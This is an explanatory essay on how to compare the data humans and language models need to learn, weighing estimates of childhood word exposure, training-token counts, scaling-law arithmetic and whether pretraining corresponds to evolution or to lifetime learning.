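# Counting evolution and childhood when comparing human and machine learning efficiency

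## Why forecasters compare how much humans and machines need to learn

People learn to talk, drive and hold down a job from far less data than AI systems use to learn similar skills. This advantage is usually called sample efficiency, meaning how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Forecasters care about the size of the advantage because it seems to bear on how soon AI could match people at most kinds of work, though they disagree even about whether it suggests this will happen sooner or later.

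In June 2026 Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, gave one of the larger estimates of the gap in his essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*. He estimates that a person who hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million tokens between birth and adulthood. Developers train frontier models, the most capable of their day, on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Patel calls this close to a million-fold difference.

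A token is the unit of text a language model reads. It can be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark (Frank, 2023, *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*). The usual rule of thumb is that one token is about three quarters of an English word, but this is a loose estimate. Anthropic puts a million tokens at roughly 555,000 words, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI for Humans*.

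Sixteen waking hours a day for eighteen years is about 105,000 hours. At 2,000 words an hour, that makes 210 million words, or 280 million tokens if a token is three-quarters of a word. Patel treats words as tokens, which makes little difference at this scale. The estimate of machine training data matters more. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times a person's 200 million, and a ratio of a million requires 200 trillion. The headline figure of a million is therefore in the upper part of Patel's range, and the bottom of that range is more than ten times lower.

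Other estimates differ. Frank, a cognitive scientist at Stanford, found a gap of up to five orders of magnitude between models and children, and of at least three between models and the most literate adults. According to the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots* (2025), a person learning language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. There is much less dispute that people learn more efficiently. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) concludes from recent research that language models are mostly less efficient than people at learning and generalising in reasoning tasks. But Frank's "at least three" orders of magnitude and Patel's six differ by a factor of a thousand, a wide range for a number that people use to predict when future developments will happen.

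### How a language model learns

A language model consists of a very long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and fixed instructions for using them to predict what comes next in a text. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a program has the model predict each next token in a huge body of text and other data. The program measures the error of each prediction, called the loss, and adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced it, so each token contributes one small correction.

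Researchers count the work in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers. A common approximation is six FLOP per parameter per token. A small model with 300 million parameters that reads 200 million tokens once therefore takes 6 × 300 million × 200 million, or 3.6 × 10^17 FLOP.

Reinforcement learning (RL) comes afterwards. The model attempts tasks in areas such as mathematics or programming, a checker marks the results, and training makes whatever led to a success more likely. Patel describes this as a way of using computation to produce good data, on which the model then trains much as it did on internet text. RL works only if the model sometimes succeeds, since otherwise there is nothing to reinforce. Patel argues that this is why developers also need enormous quantities of worked examples from human experts.

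Reinforcement learning is a slow way to learn. A student might do a textbook problem once or twice, while a model, according to Patel, generates hundreds to thousands of attempts at a single task. A pass or fail at the end of an attempt also carries at most one bit of information, however long the attempt was, whereas in pretraining the model is corrected on every token. For the longest chains of reasoning, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates a gain of less than one bit per 10,000 tokens generated.

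After training, a model's parameters stay fixed, but it can still learn a task from its prompt, the text that a user gives it. For example, a model given three invented words and their meanings can use them correctly in a sentence. This is called in-context learning, and it needs only a handful of examples. People can therefore make machines look sample-efficient by counting only the examples in the prompt, or inefficient by counting the trillions of tokens used in training. The two counts are hard to separate because, as Frank noted in 2023, in-context learning seems to emerge only after training on very large amounts of data.

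### Saving data and saving computation

The counterpart to sample efficiency is compute efficiency, which is how little computation a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. A learner can be good at one and bad at the other.

Suppose a hidden rule sorts the numbers from 1 to 1,000 into accepted and rejected, and two programs have to learn it from random examples. The first program starts with a list of about a million candidate rules and removes every rule that an example contradicts. If each example eliminates half of the remaining rules, 20 examples leave about one, after about two million checks in total. The second program records whether each number in the examples is accepted or rejected. This takes one step per example, but the program needs about 7,500 random examples on average to see all thousand numbers. The first program uses about 1/375 as much data as the second but does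 more than 250 times as much computation.

Language models allow the same trade, up to a point. Computation spent on pretraining grows about fourfold a year, while the supply of web text grows by about 3%, so Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how good a model they could train on a fixed corpus with no limit on computation. Their corpus had 200 million tokens, the same as Patel's figure for a human upbringing. Repeating the text and enlarging the model both helped at first, then made the results worse as the models began to fit chance details of the training text. Tuning weight decay, a standard penalty on large parameter values, to as much as 30 times its usual strength improved the results. Training several models separately and averaging their predictions improved them further. Three models of 300 million parameters, each trained on 16 passes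 through the corpus, beat the best result the researchers projected for a single model of any size. By the approximation above, training those three models took about 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP, or 48 times as much as training one such model on a single pass.

Kim and colleagues estimate that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to match the result of letting both the number of models and their size grow without limit. They got that figure by extending fitted curves, and it concerns small models. If it is right, the saving would greatly help a developer who is running out of text, but it would barely reduce a gap of 50,000 times or more.

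Developers have also had little reason to economise on data. According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), earlier work found that up to four passes over the same text do nearly as well as fresh text, but the benefit of further passes fades quickly. Running a model costs money every time somebody uses it, however, so developers usually save money on deployed models by making them smaller and training them on more tokens. A frontier model's token count therefore partly reflects these costs, and overstates the minimum data the same methods would have needed.

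### What a learner brings to the data

Forecasters can also compare how much skill humans and machines gain from the same amount of data. Frank told *MIT Technology Review* in August 2026 that toddlers begin producing sentences after hearing 10 to 30 million words, as reported in *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026). If you train GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on 30 million words, Frank said, "you get a nonsense generator; you don't get a kid".

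Part of the explanation must lie in what the learner had before it encountered its first word. A learner's prior, or inductive bias, is whatever makes it favour some conclusions over others before it sees the data. In the hidden-rule example, the first program's prior was its list of candidates.

Bayesian statistics gives the idea numbers. A joke shop sells two kinds of coin in equal quantities, one that lands heads nine times in ten and one that lands tails nine times in ten. Ann knows this. Bob does not, and starts out thinking every degree of bias equally likely. They watch the same coin, and it comes up heads twice. Two heads are 81 times as probable with the heads-heavy coin as with the other (0.81 against 0.01), so Ann now gives the heads-heavy coin a probability of 81/82. Her probability of heads on the next toss is

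81/82 × 0.9 + 1/82 × 0.1 = 73/82, or about 0.89.

Bob's even spread of belief leads to a simple rule: add one to the number of heads, add two to the number of tosses, and divide. After two heads he is at 3/4. After 80 tosses, 72 of them heads, he is at 73/82, exactly where Ann was after two. (A lucky run at the start could take Bob that high sooner, but the next tail would knock him back.)

A prior helps only as far as it fits the world. If Ann tosses a fair coin 100 times and gets 52 heads, she will put the chance of another head at almost 90%, while Bob will put it at 52%. Ann's answer after two tosses also relied on earlier data, because somebody had to find out what the shop sells. The difficulty in comparing a child with a machine is, more or less, deciding whether to count this kind of earlier work.

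People behave rather like Ann in the number game, an experiment in which a participant sees one or more numbers that fit an unknown concept and judges which other numbers fit it too. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) compares people, a GPT model and a Bayesian model on this task. People's answers were about as close to the Bayesian model's after one example as after several. The GPT model rarely generalised from a single example and needed more. This is good evidence that people had the more useful prior for the game, but not about where they got it, because adults have had years of school in which to learn about even numbers and multiples of ten.

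### The two processes behind a human adult

A person's priors come from two processes, one nested inside the other. The outer process is evolutionary search, the variation and selection that produced the human genome. The genome guides the growth of a brain with some initial wiring, ways of changing with experience, and things it finds rewarding. Priors that come from the genome and development rather than from experience are called innate. The inner process is lifetime learning, which is everything a person learns from birth onward, and it changes the connections in that person's brain. Children inherit their parents' genes but not these learned connections, so each child has to start learning again, with help from what earlier people taught or wrote down.

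The amount of experience a person needs to learn to drive depends heavily on where the count begins. Patel estimates that a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice. Some object that the teenager also has some 16 years of experience with moving objects, but Patel finds that even with those years included, the total is at least three to four orders of magnitude below what Waymo's and Tesla's self-driving programmes have needed. *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*, an essay by Samuel Knoche, instead describes the teenager as fine-tuned on driving after roughly two decades of pretraining. Sixteen years of waking life is about 93,000 hours, so including them multiplies the human total by more than 4,000. A wider count could also include the evolution that produced the teenager's eyes and sense of space, and, for machines, the years engineers spent trying out designs and discarding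 most of them.

### Why the count matters to timelines

People who accept the same gap can make opposite forecasts. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks a much better, more brain-like algorithm remains to be discovered and would run on very modest hardware, so it could arrive suddenly. He relies mainly on an estimate of how much the brain computes, with sample efficiency as further support. Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, infers that AI lacks something nobody knows how to supply, and so is far from human-level. *AI Learning Efficiency*, a web essay by the parent of a four-month-old, makes a similar argument. Knoche rejects both conclusions and expects human-like learning to require more computation. Patel doubts that companies need to close the gap for common office tasks, since they can spread the cost of one wasteful training run over billions of uses.

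Both Byrnes's reading and Bouchard's need a large gap to survive a fair count. If a factor of a million is left once everything is in, some major ingredient is probably missing. If the remainder is ten, ordinary engineering might cover it. The entries in such a count are these:

1. the machine's data, which depends on the stage of training that one compares with a person's learning;
2. the words a child hears;
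3. what a child sees;
4. what people already know when a test begins, and how much of that is innate;
5. the knowledge that a genome could carry;
6. the computation that evolution used, which some forecasters treat as a biological anchor, a quantity from biology from which they estimate the computation needed to train a transformative AI;
7. the skill that a model reaches when researchers train it on the data of a childhood;
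8. the distance that each of these choices moves a forecast.

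## Choosing the machine stage to compare and counting its data

A person has an evolutionary history, a childhood and whatever practice a new skill takes. A language model has pretraining, usually some reinforcement learning, and then a prompt. There is no settled way to match the human stages to the machine ones, and the choice can change the data gap more than any dispute over how many words a child hears. Pretraining's trillions of tokens all count in a comparison with childhood if pretraining is matched to childhood, but none of them count if it is matched to evolution.

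### What corresponds to evolution

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and early member of OpenAI, leans towards comparing pretraining with evolution. In October 2025 he told Patel, in *AGI is still a decade away*, that he calls pretraining "crappy evolution". His example is a newborn zebra, which runs after its mother within minutes. It has had no time to learn this, so the ability must be largely built into its brain. Engineers cannot rerun evolution, but they can give a network some initial knowledge and intelligence by training it to imitate documents from the internet.

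Karpathy distinguishes the facts that a model learns in pretraining from the internal procedures it develops for continuing patterns, which make in-context learning possible. He would like to keep the procedures and remove much of the knowledge, because he suspects it holds models back. A forecaster who leaves pretraining tokens out of the count because pretraining substitutes for evolution presumably wants to leave out only the tokens that produced the procedures, but nobody knows how many did.

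Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, places pretraining somewhere between evolution and human learning. In February 2026 he told Patel, in *We are near the end of the exponential*, that models start from random parameters, whereas a human brain starts with its regions already connected to particular inputs and outputs. Pretraining and RL therefore have to supply some of what people inherit as well as some of what they learn. He places in-context learning between a person's long-term and short-term learning. This description is reasonable, but it does not specify what share of the trillions of tokens to count as evolution, which could be anything from almost none to almost all. Amodei accepts that the difference in sample efficiency is real and puzzling, but guesses that it will not matter.

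Patel objected to Karpathy that evolution provides an algorithm for finding knowledge, while pretraining provides the knowledge itself. He points out that the genome is too small to specify every connection in a brain. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he suggests that evolution did something closer to choosing loss functions and hyperparameters, the settings that engineers fix before training starts, and that the parameters are then adjusted within a lifetime. Karpathy agreed that the genome must encode learning algorithms that take over after birth.

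Byrnes makes a similar pairing in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of what people can.) He compares the genome to the code that engineers write to train an agent to play Pac-Man, a lifetime of learning to the training run, and an adult to the trained agent. Evolution has no counterpart in the run because the engineers take its place. One reason he gives is that people invented every familiar learning algorithm, much as the Wright brothers designed their aeroplane using ideas from birds. He also argues that automated search suits programs that are very complicated but take little compute to run, such as image classifiers, whereas learning algorithms are fairly simple and take a great deal of compute to run.

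Byrnes was predicting how engineers will build AGI, not proposing this as a rule for counting data. As a rule, it would be the strictest available, because every token of pretraining would be compared with the 200 million of a childhood, and only the research that produced the code would be compared with evolution. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* gives a more general reason to keep the levels separate. It describes many systems as a slow, data-intensive outer process, such as survival or bankruptcy, that trains a fast, data-efficient inner one. If efficient learners usually arise this way, comparing a machine's outer process with a person's inner one will always make the machine look inefficient.

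If the genome holds little knowledge, its code may largely encode training signals, according to Adam Marblestone, who worked on neuroscience at Google DeepMind and now runs Convergent Research. His Asterisk essay *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* argues that AI researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but have neglected the signals that drive learning. In December 2025 he told Patel, in *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, that evolution may have built many loss functions for different brain areas, which switch on at different stages of development to form a curriculum.

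Drawing on Byrnes's work, Marblestone divides the brain into a steering part and a learning part. The steering part has innate reactions, such as flinching when something small and dark skitters towards the body. The learning part learns to predict those reactions from everything else it knows, so a person can shudder when told there is a spider on their back, even though evolution didn't prepare the brain for English sentences about spiders. A few innate signals could therefore replace a lot of experience without the genome having to store many facts. However, Marblestone calls this idea a hunch, and Knoche reads Byrnes himself as doubting that rewards explain much of the gap between human and machine learning efficiency.

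Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs SSI, doubts that pretraining has any human analogue. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that a fifteen-year-old has had a tiny fraction of a pretrained model's data and knows much less, but knows it more deeply. He grants that evolution may explain a good deal about vision, hearing and movement, which mattered to our ancestors for hundreds of millions of years. Mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to explain. If people also learn these quickly, Sutskever argues, they probably have better learning machinery in general and not just a complicated set of priors.

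Sutskever's argument is strong against the view that inherited knowledge explains the whole gap. It is weaker against the view that mathematics draws on older abilities, since a twelve-year-old starting algebra already has language, a sense of space and years of school. Evolution would also have produced the better learning machinery, so the argument is about what evolution supplied and doesn't settle how much of evolution's work a fair count should include.

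### Skill relative to priors and experience

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet proposed defining intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, taking into account its priors, its experience and how hard it is to generalise. Skill alone is a poor guide to intelligence because a developer with unlimited data, or unlimited freedom to build in the answers, can make a system that performs very well but barely generalises.

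Chollet's formal version measures information by the length of the shortest program that would produce it. Leaving out the weights and averages, a system's score for learning a task to a given level is

generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

The denominator includes only information that is relevant to the task. It therefore makes no difference whether a forecaster counts a teenager's first sixteen years as priors or as experience, as long as they are counted. However, nobody can compute these quantities in general, let alone for a brain. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, also questions whether intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, but accepts that such efficiency is one sign of it, which is all that a comparison of data needs to assume.

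### Learning to drive

Driving shows how much this classification matters. A teenager who practices driving for 20 hours has already been awake for about 93,000. According to Knoche, Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles autonomously, and Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion with its supervised system switched on. At an assumed average of 30 miles an hour, that is 6.7 million hours for Waymo and 330 million for Tesla.

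| Human experience counted | Waymo's multiple | Tesla's multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 20 hours of practice | 330,000 | 17 million |
| Practice and 16 years of waking life | 70 | 3,600 |

Patel's estimate that a gap of three to four orders of magnitude remains after including childhood fits Tesla's mileage. Waymo's mileage leaves a gap of a little under two orders of magnitude. Both figures are imprecise because a fleet's mileage is not the same as the data its developers trained on, and Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles. The skill levels also differ, since a company selling driverless rides needs a far better driver than somebody with 20 hours of practice.

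Knoche adds that the network that steers a Tesla has to run on a computer in the car. The version he describes has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters. The brain has over a thousand times as many synapses (connections between neurons). Smaller models generally need more data to reach the same performance, so some of the mileage may be compensating for the computer's limited memory.

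Byrnes agrees that comparing a teenager's lessons with Waymo's entire training is unfair. He proposes giving any existing general learning algorithm the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with videos and books, and then 30 hours in a real car. He is confident that none would drive as well as a person, because otherwise somebody would have taken this far easier route. Knoche replies that such a system might be too big for a car's computer. He gives a 60% chance that a hugely enlarged version of an existing game-playing algorithm could learn to drive like a person from about two years of varied driving. Neither has experimental evidence for his prediction, but if Knoche is right, the gap in driving data could disappear, since two years is at most 17,500 hours, less than the teenager's waking life.

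### New skills after pretraining

Patel has another argument that does not depend on which stage of machine training is matched with which stage of human learning. Even if pretraining only catches a model up with evolution and schooling, one can compare how much data the model and a person each need to learn the next skill. A person who can program does not need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. Patel says that AI developers, by contrast, use at least hundreds of experts for each skill to write example solutions, marking schemes and explanations of their reasoning. He mentions job listings for specialists who turn old documents into polished Word files.

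This is probably the hardest of Patel's points to answer, but his evidence is about what developers buy, which may be much more than models need. A company that can spread the cost over billions of sessions has good reason to pay for reliability in unusual cases, and Patel cites no test of how few examples would have been enough.

Amodei told Patel that developers build so many RL tasks to help models generalise, not to teach each skill separately. OpenAI's GPT-1 trained on a narrow range of fiction and generalised poorly, while GPT-2 trained on a broad range of web text and began to generalise. Amodei expects the same to happen as RL tasks become more varied. If he is right, the experts' examples are more like extra schooling, and counting each batch towards a single skill overstates the data needed to learn that skill. Sutskever was less hopeful when he spoke to Patel. He compared today's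 models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, and contrasted them with one who does well after 100 hours and goes on to have the better career.

In-context learning suggests a more direct reply. Knoche observes that a leading model can often learn a new notation from one example, or use an unfamiliar programming interface after reading the documentation once. By that measure, it needs about as many examples as a person does. Amodei adds that models learn well within prompts of up to a million tokens. At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, a million tokens is equivalent to 500 hours, or a month of waking life.

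Patel responds by asking why companies still pay for training tasks that teach models to use Slack if models can learn such things on the job. Both observations can be true, because models may learn quickly from a prompt when the new material is close to what they know but still need training for anything deeper. Models also lose what they learn from a prompt once the prompt is gone, unless somebody saves it, whereas a new employee remembers most of what they learned in their first month.

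In a conversation with Karpathy, Patel compared how much storage Llama 3, an open model from Meta, uses per token in training and in a prompt. The 70-billion-parameter version trained on 15 trillion tokens, which works out at about 0.07 bits of parameter storage per token. Its working memory grows by 320 kilobytes for each prompt token, or 35 million times as much. But this ratio compares storage space, so it is a poor measure of learning. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative estimates that a token can convey at most about 16 bits, so nearly all of the 320 kilobytes must be something other than new information.

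### What to count as machine data

If all of pretraining counts, text is the largest part of a language model's data. Knoche lists the corpora of several open models from 2024 and 2025, which compare with Patel's 200 million tokens as follows.

| Model | Training tokens | Multiple of 200 million |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.8 trillion | 74,000 |
| Llama 3.1 | 15 trillion | 75,000 |
| Qwen 3 | 36 trillion | 180,000 |
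| Llama 4 Scout | 40 trillion | 200,000 |

Companies with the strongest closed models rarely publish such totals, so Patel's range for the frontier is an estimate. Even 100 trillion tokens would give a ratio of only 500,000, and the ratios for the open models are well below that.

A token total may count the same text several times. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates the number of unique tokens from the number processed, which is the unique tokens multiplied by the passes over them. A model that makes 16 passes over 200 million unique tokens, Patel's figure for a childhood, processes 3.2 billion. Unique tokens are the better measure of sample efficiency, since rereading takes computation but no new data. The comparison with a child is still inexact, because Patel's figure counts a repeated phrase such as "put your shoes on" every time.

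Byrnes points out that images and video also belong in the machine's total if the human total includes what a person sees. He guesses that they would add a lot but gives no figure. Robots depend on another kind of data, demonstrations by people. According to Patel, a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not been enough for robots to do complex, open-ended work.

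Reinforcement learning is the hardest stage to count, because the model writes most of the tokens itself. An early version of the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens on each problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition. If a model made 1,000 attempts at one problem and wrote 10,000 tokens each time, it would produce 10 million tokens, and twenty such problems would use as many as Patel's entire childhood. That comparison is hardly fair, though, because nobody counts a student's own thoughts and crossings-out among the words the student has heard.

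Counting information gives a very different result. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel considers a learner that gives the right answer with probability p. A teacher who reveals the answer provides −log₂ p bits. A marker who says only "right" or "wrong" provides, on average,

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

If a learner has a one in 100,000 chance of answering correctly, a teacher's answer provides 16.6 bits of information, while a marker's verdict of right or wrong provides about 0.0002 bits on average. If the chance is one in two, each provides one bit.

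The thousand attempts above can yield at most 1,000 bits in total. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative estimates that pretraining offers about 3 bits per token for most of the run, so about 330 tokens of ordinary text, or a page, offer the same amount of information. The same problem can therefore count as 10 million tokens or as about a page of text, depending on whether we count tokens or bits. Bits also differ in usefulness. Those from RL concern how to do the task, while many of those from web text concern the exact wording of hastily written comments. People also learn far more from an attempt than whether it succeeded. Patel gives the example of an entrepreneur, whose experience owes very little to the single bit of whether their last company succeeded.

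### Imagined and replayed experience

Some systems learn more from a small amount of data by building a world model, an internal simulator of their surroundings, and practising inside it. EfficientZero V2, which Knoche describes, plays Atari video games this way. It learns to predict the results of its moves, uses those predictions to search ahead before it acts, and relearns from old games using its improved model. Researchers allowed it 100,000 steps in each game, about two hours of play. On a scale where the human baseline is 1, its mean score was 2.43 and its median 1.29.

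A few very high scores raise that mean, and the system beat the human score in only 15 of 26 games. In Private Eye, which requires long exploration for rare rewards, it scored about 100 against a human score of about 70,000.

Dreamer 4 learned the building game Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play. It then practised inside its own simulator and became the first system to obtain diamonds, a difficult goal in the game, without playing the actual game. Earlier systems that did worse had used 100 times as much data. In another test, the researchers gave it the players' keyboard and mouse actions for only 100 of the 2,500 hours, and it still learned most of what those actions do.

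A machine's total experience can depend heavily on whether the count includes experience it generated itself. EfficientZero V2 had two hours of experience, or more if what it simulated internally also counts. AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the strategy game StarCraft II, learned from about 18 years of human games and then, by Knoche's estimate, from 13,300 years of games against itself. Leaving out the self-play cuts its experience by a factor of about 700.

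Byrnes objects to leaving such things out. DeepMind's AlphaZero played 40 million games against itself, and he would still want to know that number even if only 100 of them had needed a real board. People also replay memories and imagine moves, but they pay little attention to their senses while doing so. Replay therefore takes the place of new experience, and a count of waking hours already covers it. He accepts that the techniques help a developer who is short of data, but he thinks they are largely irrelevant to comparing human learning with a machine's.

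Whether he is right depends on how much people rehearse without noticing, and how fast. One reader of Knoche's essay suggested that unconscious simulation might run orders of magnitude faster than real life, which Byrnes finds implausible. Replay during eight hours of sleep could add at most eight hours of experience to sixteen waking hours, unless it ran faster than the original experience. It seems most useful to record data and computation separately. For EfficientZero V2, the two hours of game data would count toward sample efficiency, and the large amount of imagined play would count as computation.

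### How much data a larger model could save

Larger models need less data to reach a given loss, but Patel concludes in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that the brain's size could not explain human efficiency. He puts the brain at 100 trillion synapses and frontier models at about 5 trillion parameters, and supposes that one synapse is equivalent to one parameter. He says that even infinitely many parameters would cut the data needed only about tenfold.

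His figure comes from the Chinchilla scaling law, which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted in 2022 to the results of many training runs:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The next term is the penalty for too few parameters, and the last is the penalty for too little data. A, B, a and b are fitted constants.

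Training takes about 6ND FLOP, so with a fixed budget a model with 1% more parameters must train on about 1% less data. The extra parameters reduce the size penalty by a% of its value, and the lost data increases the data penalty by b% of its value. At the best split these changes cancel:

a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b, which means that A/N^a = (b/a) × B/D^b.

The two penalties together are therefore (1 + b/a) × B/D^b. Now let the number of parameters grow without limit, so that the size penalty vanishes. The developer can cut the data to a smaller amount D′, at which the data penalty alone is as large as both penalties were before:

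B/D′^b = (1 + b/a) × B/D^b, so D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b).

Hoffmann and colleagues found a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, which gives a factor of about 8.5. Besiroglu and colleagues corrected the fit in 2024, and their exponents of about 0.35 and 0.37 give about 7. Patel's factor of ten is therefore slightly too high. A model with 20 times as many parameters, which is Patel's ratio of the brain to a frontier model, would need only about a quarter of the data. Dividing even the lowest headline ratio of 50,000 by 8.5 leaves almost 6,000.

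The calculation assumes that the developer started from the best split of computation between parameters and data. Kim and colleagues note that developers who want models that are cheap to run may use 2,000 tokens per parameter, against about 20 in the Chinchilla recipe. For the same computation, such a model has a tenth of the best number of parameters and ten times the data. The formula then implies that unlimited parameters would cut the data needed by a factor of 160 to 200, depending on the fit. By Patel's figures, frontier models are much nearer the Chinchilla ratio, so a factor of ten is about right for them, but it would be far too low for a small model trained on an enormous corpus.

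Loss is also a questionable measure of skill. Knoche notes that language models from 2022 already predicted the next token better than people can. People never reach a frontier model's loss, however much they read, so we cannot use the formula to calculate how much data they would need to match it. That loss also partly reflects facts from across the web that no educated adult knows, the kind of knowledge Karpathy would be glad to remove.

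Another objection is that the law describes one training recipe, a single pass over plentiful text. It implies that extra parameters always help, but this held for Kim and colleagues' models only after they strengthened the weight decay. The size penalty then shrank with an exponent of 1.02, three times Chinchilla's 0.34.

Xu and colleagues found a problem in the form of the equation. Because Chinchilla adds the two penalties separately, it implies that going from 100 million to 400 million tokens improves every model's loss by the same amount, whatever the model's size. They trained five sizes of model, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on between 100 million and 400 million unique tokens. The larger the model, the more it gained from extra data. They propose this formula instead, where U is the number of unique tokens:

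L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ).

The constant ρ sets how sharply a model passes from being short of parameters to being short of data. Xu and colleagues fitted the new law and Chinchilla's to the runs with up to 300 million tokens, then used them to predict the losses at 400 million. The typical error was 0.006 for the new law and 0.031 for Chinchilla's.

Patel relied explicitly on the separate penalties, so his factor of ten needs recalculating for this kind of training. His broader conclusion holds up better, because even with unlimited parameters the new formula still has a term that only more data can reduce.

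### Training on scarce data with ample computation

Developers can change how they train a model as well as its size. In the 5.17-fold data saving that Kim and colleagues estimated, much stronger weight decay with models of unlimited size accounts for a factor of 2.29, and averaging many models accounts for the rest. Without extrapolation, a single model saved a factor of 2.09 and an average of five saved 3.75. Xu and colleagues also trained the model on copies of the text with random tokens hidden, which discourages memorising, and estimated that this was worth about 1.3 times as much data. Even if the two gains combined fully, which nobody has shown, the total saving would be less than sevenfold.

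Kim and colleagues had a more striking result with an already pretrained model. They further trained the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on 4 billion tokens of mathematics. An average of eight such models scored 40.6% across three mathematics tests, while a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%. The researchers count this as a 17.5-fold saving in data.

Some of the difference reflects a weak comparison, since the run on 73 billion tokens used another team's original settings. On the smaller corpus, better settings and repeated passes over the data had already raised a single model's score from 30.6% to 35.8%. But the weak comparison also makes the result more relevant to Patel's argument about new skills, and less favourable to it, because developers had been using many times more data than they needed to add a skill.

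Synthetic data offers another route. Knoche describes work by Yang and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to write one document from another on a related subject, then used it to expand the corpus it had learned from. In runs of up to a trillion tokens, this achieved up to about 60% of the improvement in question answering that came from 20 times as much unique text. Lee and colleagues (2026) began training a model on 160 million tokens of patterns generated by simple rules on a grid, which prepared it for language better than 1.6 billion tokens of web text did. The patterns contain no facts about the world, so they work more like a prior than like experience, and a count of real data would leave them out.

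Kim and colleagues expect their savings to persist with more data because the fitted curves for the old and new recipes fall at similar rates. But their largest corpus for training from scratch had 1.6 billion tokens, about a ten-thousandth of Llama 3.1's. Even if the 17.5-fold saving from mathematics applied to all of pretraining, a 50,000-fold gap would shrink only to about 2,900-fold.

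## Counting the words a child hears

Comparisons of human and machine learning usually give the amount of human data as a single number, such as Patel's 200 million tokens. Nobody has recorded everything one person heard between birth and adulthood, so every such number is an extrapolation. Researchers record a small sample of a child's hours, count the words, and multiply the hourly rate by an assumed number of waking hours. Careful estimates can differ severalfold because researchers sample different hours or disagree about which words to count.

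### Home visits

The older way to collect a sample was to visit families with a tape recorder. Betty Hart and Todd Risley, two American psychologists, recorded families in Kansas City for an hour a month until the children were three, then transcribed the tapes. In *Meaningful Differences in the Everyday Experience of Young American Children* (1995), they reported that parents in professional jobs spoke an average of 2,153 words an hour to their child, working-class parents 1,251, and parents on welfare 616.

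Hart and Risley assumed 100 waking hours a week, or 5,200 a year. Over three years, the lowest group average comes to 9.6 million words and the highest to 33.6 million. Researchers still use this range. *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023), which tests neural networks trained on speech to children, gives it as 10 to 33 million words by age three. Both ends are averages, so some of the children must have heard fewer words than the lowest or more than the highest.

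Douglas Sperry and colleagues later analysed home observations from five other American communities in *Reexamining the Verbal Environments of Children From Different Socioeconomic Backgrounds* (2019). Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, combines hand-transcribed data from the two studies and gets a typical rate of 1,537 words an hour from adults to the child. He assumes twelve waking hours a day, or about 365 a month:

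1,537 words an hour × 365 hours a month = 561,000 words a month.

At that rate, a child hears 20 million words by age 3, 81 million by 12 and 121 million by 18. About two thirds of children should fall within a factor of 1.71 of the typical rate, which gives a range of 12 to 35 million words by age 3.

Frank applies one rate to the whole of early childhood. He checked this assumption against four other sets of recordings, in which the number of words adults spoke per hour barely changed between the ages of 8 and 36 months. He did not check older ages, so the totals for 12 and 18 years depend on a guess, which may be roughly right, that a teenager hears about as much speech as a toddler.

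### All-day recorders

*From data to discovery* describes LENA (Language Environment Analysis) as the most common tool in the field. The child wears a small recorder in the pocket of a vest, often for a whole day. Software cuts the recording into stretches of at least 0.6 seconds and labels each one as the child, another child, a woman, a man, a television or other device, noise, overlapping sounds or silence. A program then estimates the number of words from the speech sounds, using only clear adult speech from nearby, without identifying the words.

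Jill Gilkerson and colleagues (2017), in *Mapping the Early Language Environment Using All-Day Recordings and Automated Analysis*, used LENA to analyze 3,213 twelve-hour recordings of children aged 2 to 48 months. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) takes an average of about 13,000 words a day, or 19 million in the first four years, from their results. That is roughly 1,080 words an hour over a twelve-hour day. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), the report on a competition to train language models on child-sized corpora, uses the same study to give a range of 2 to 7 million words a year.

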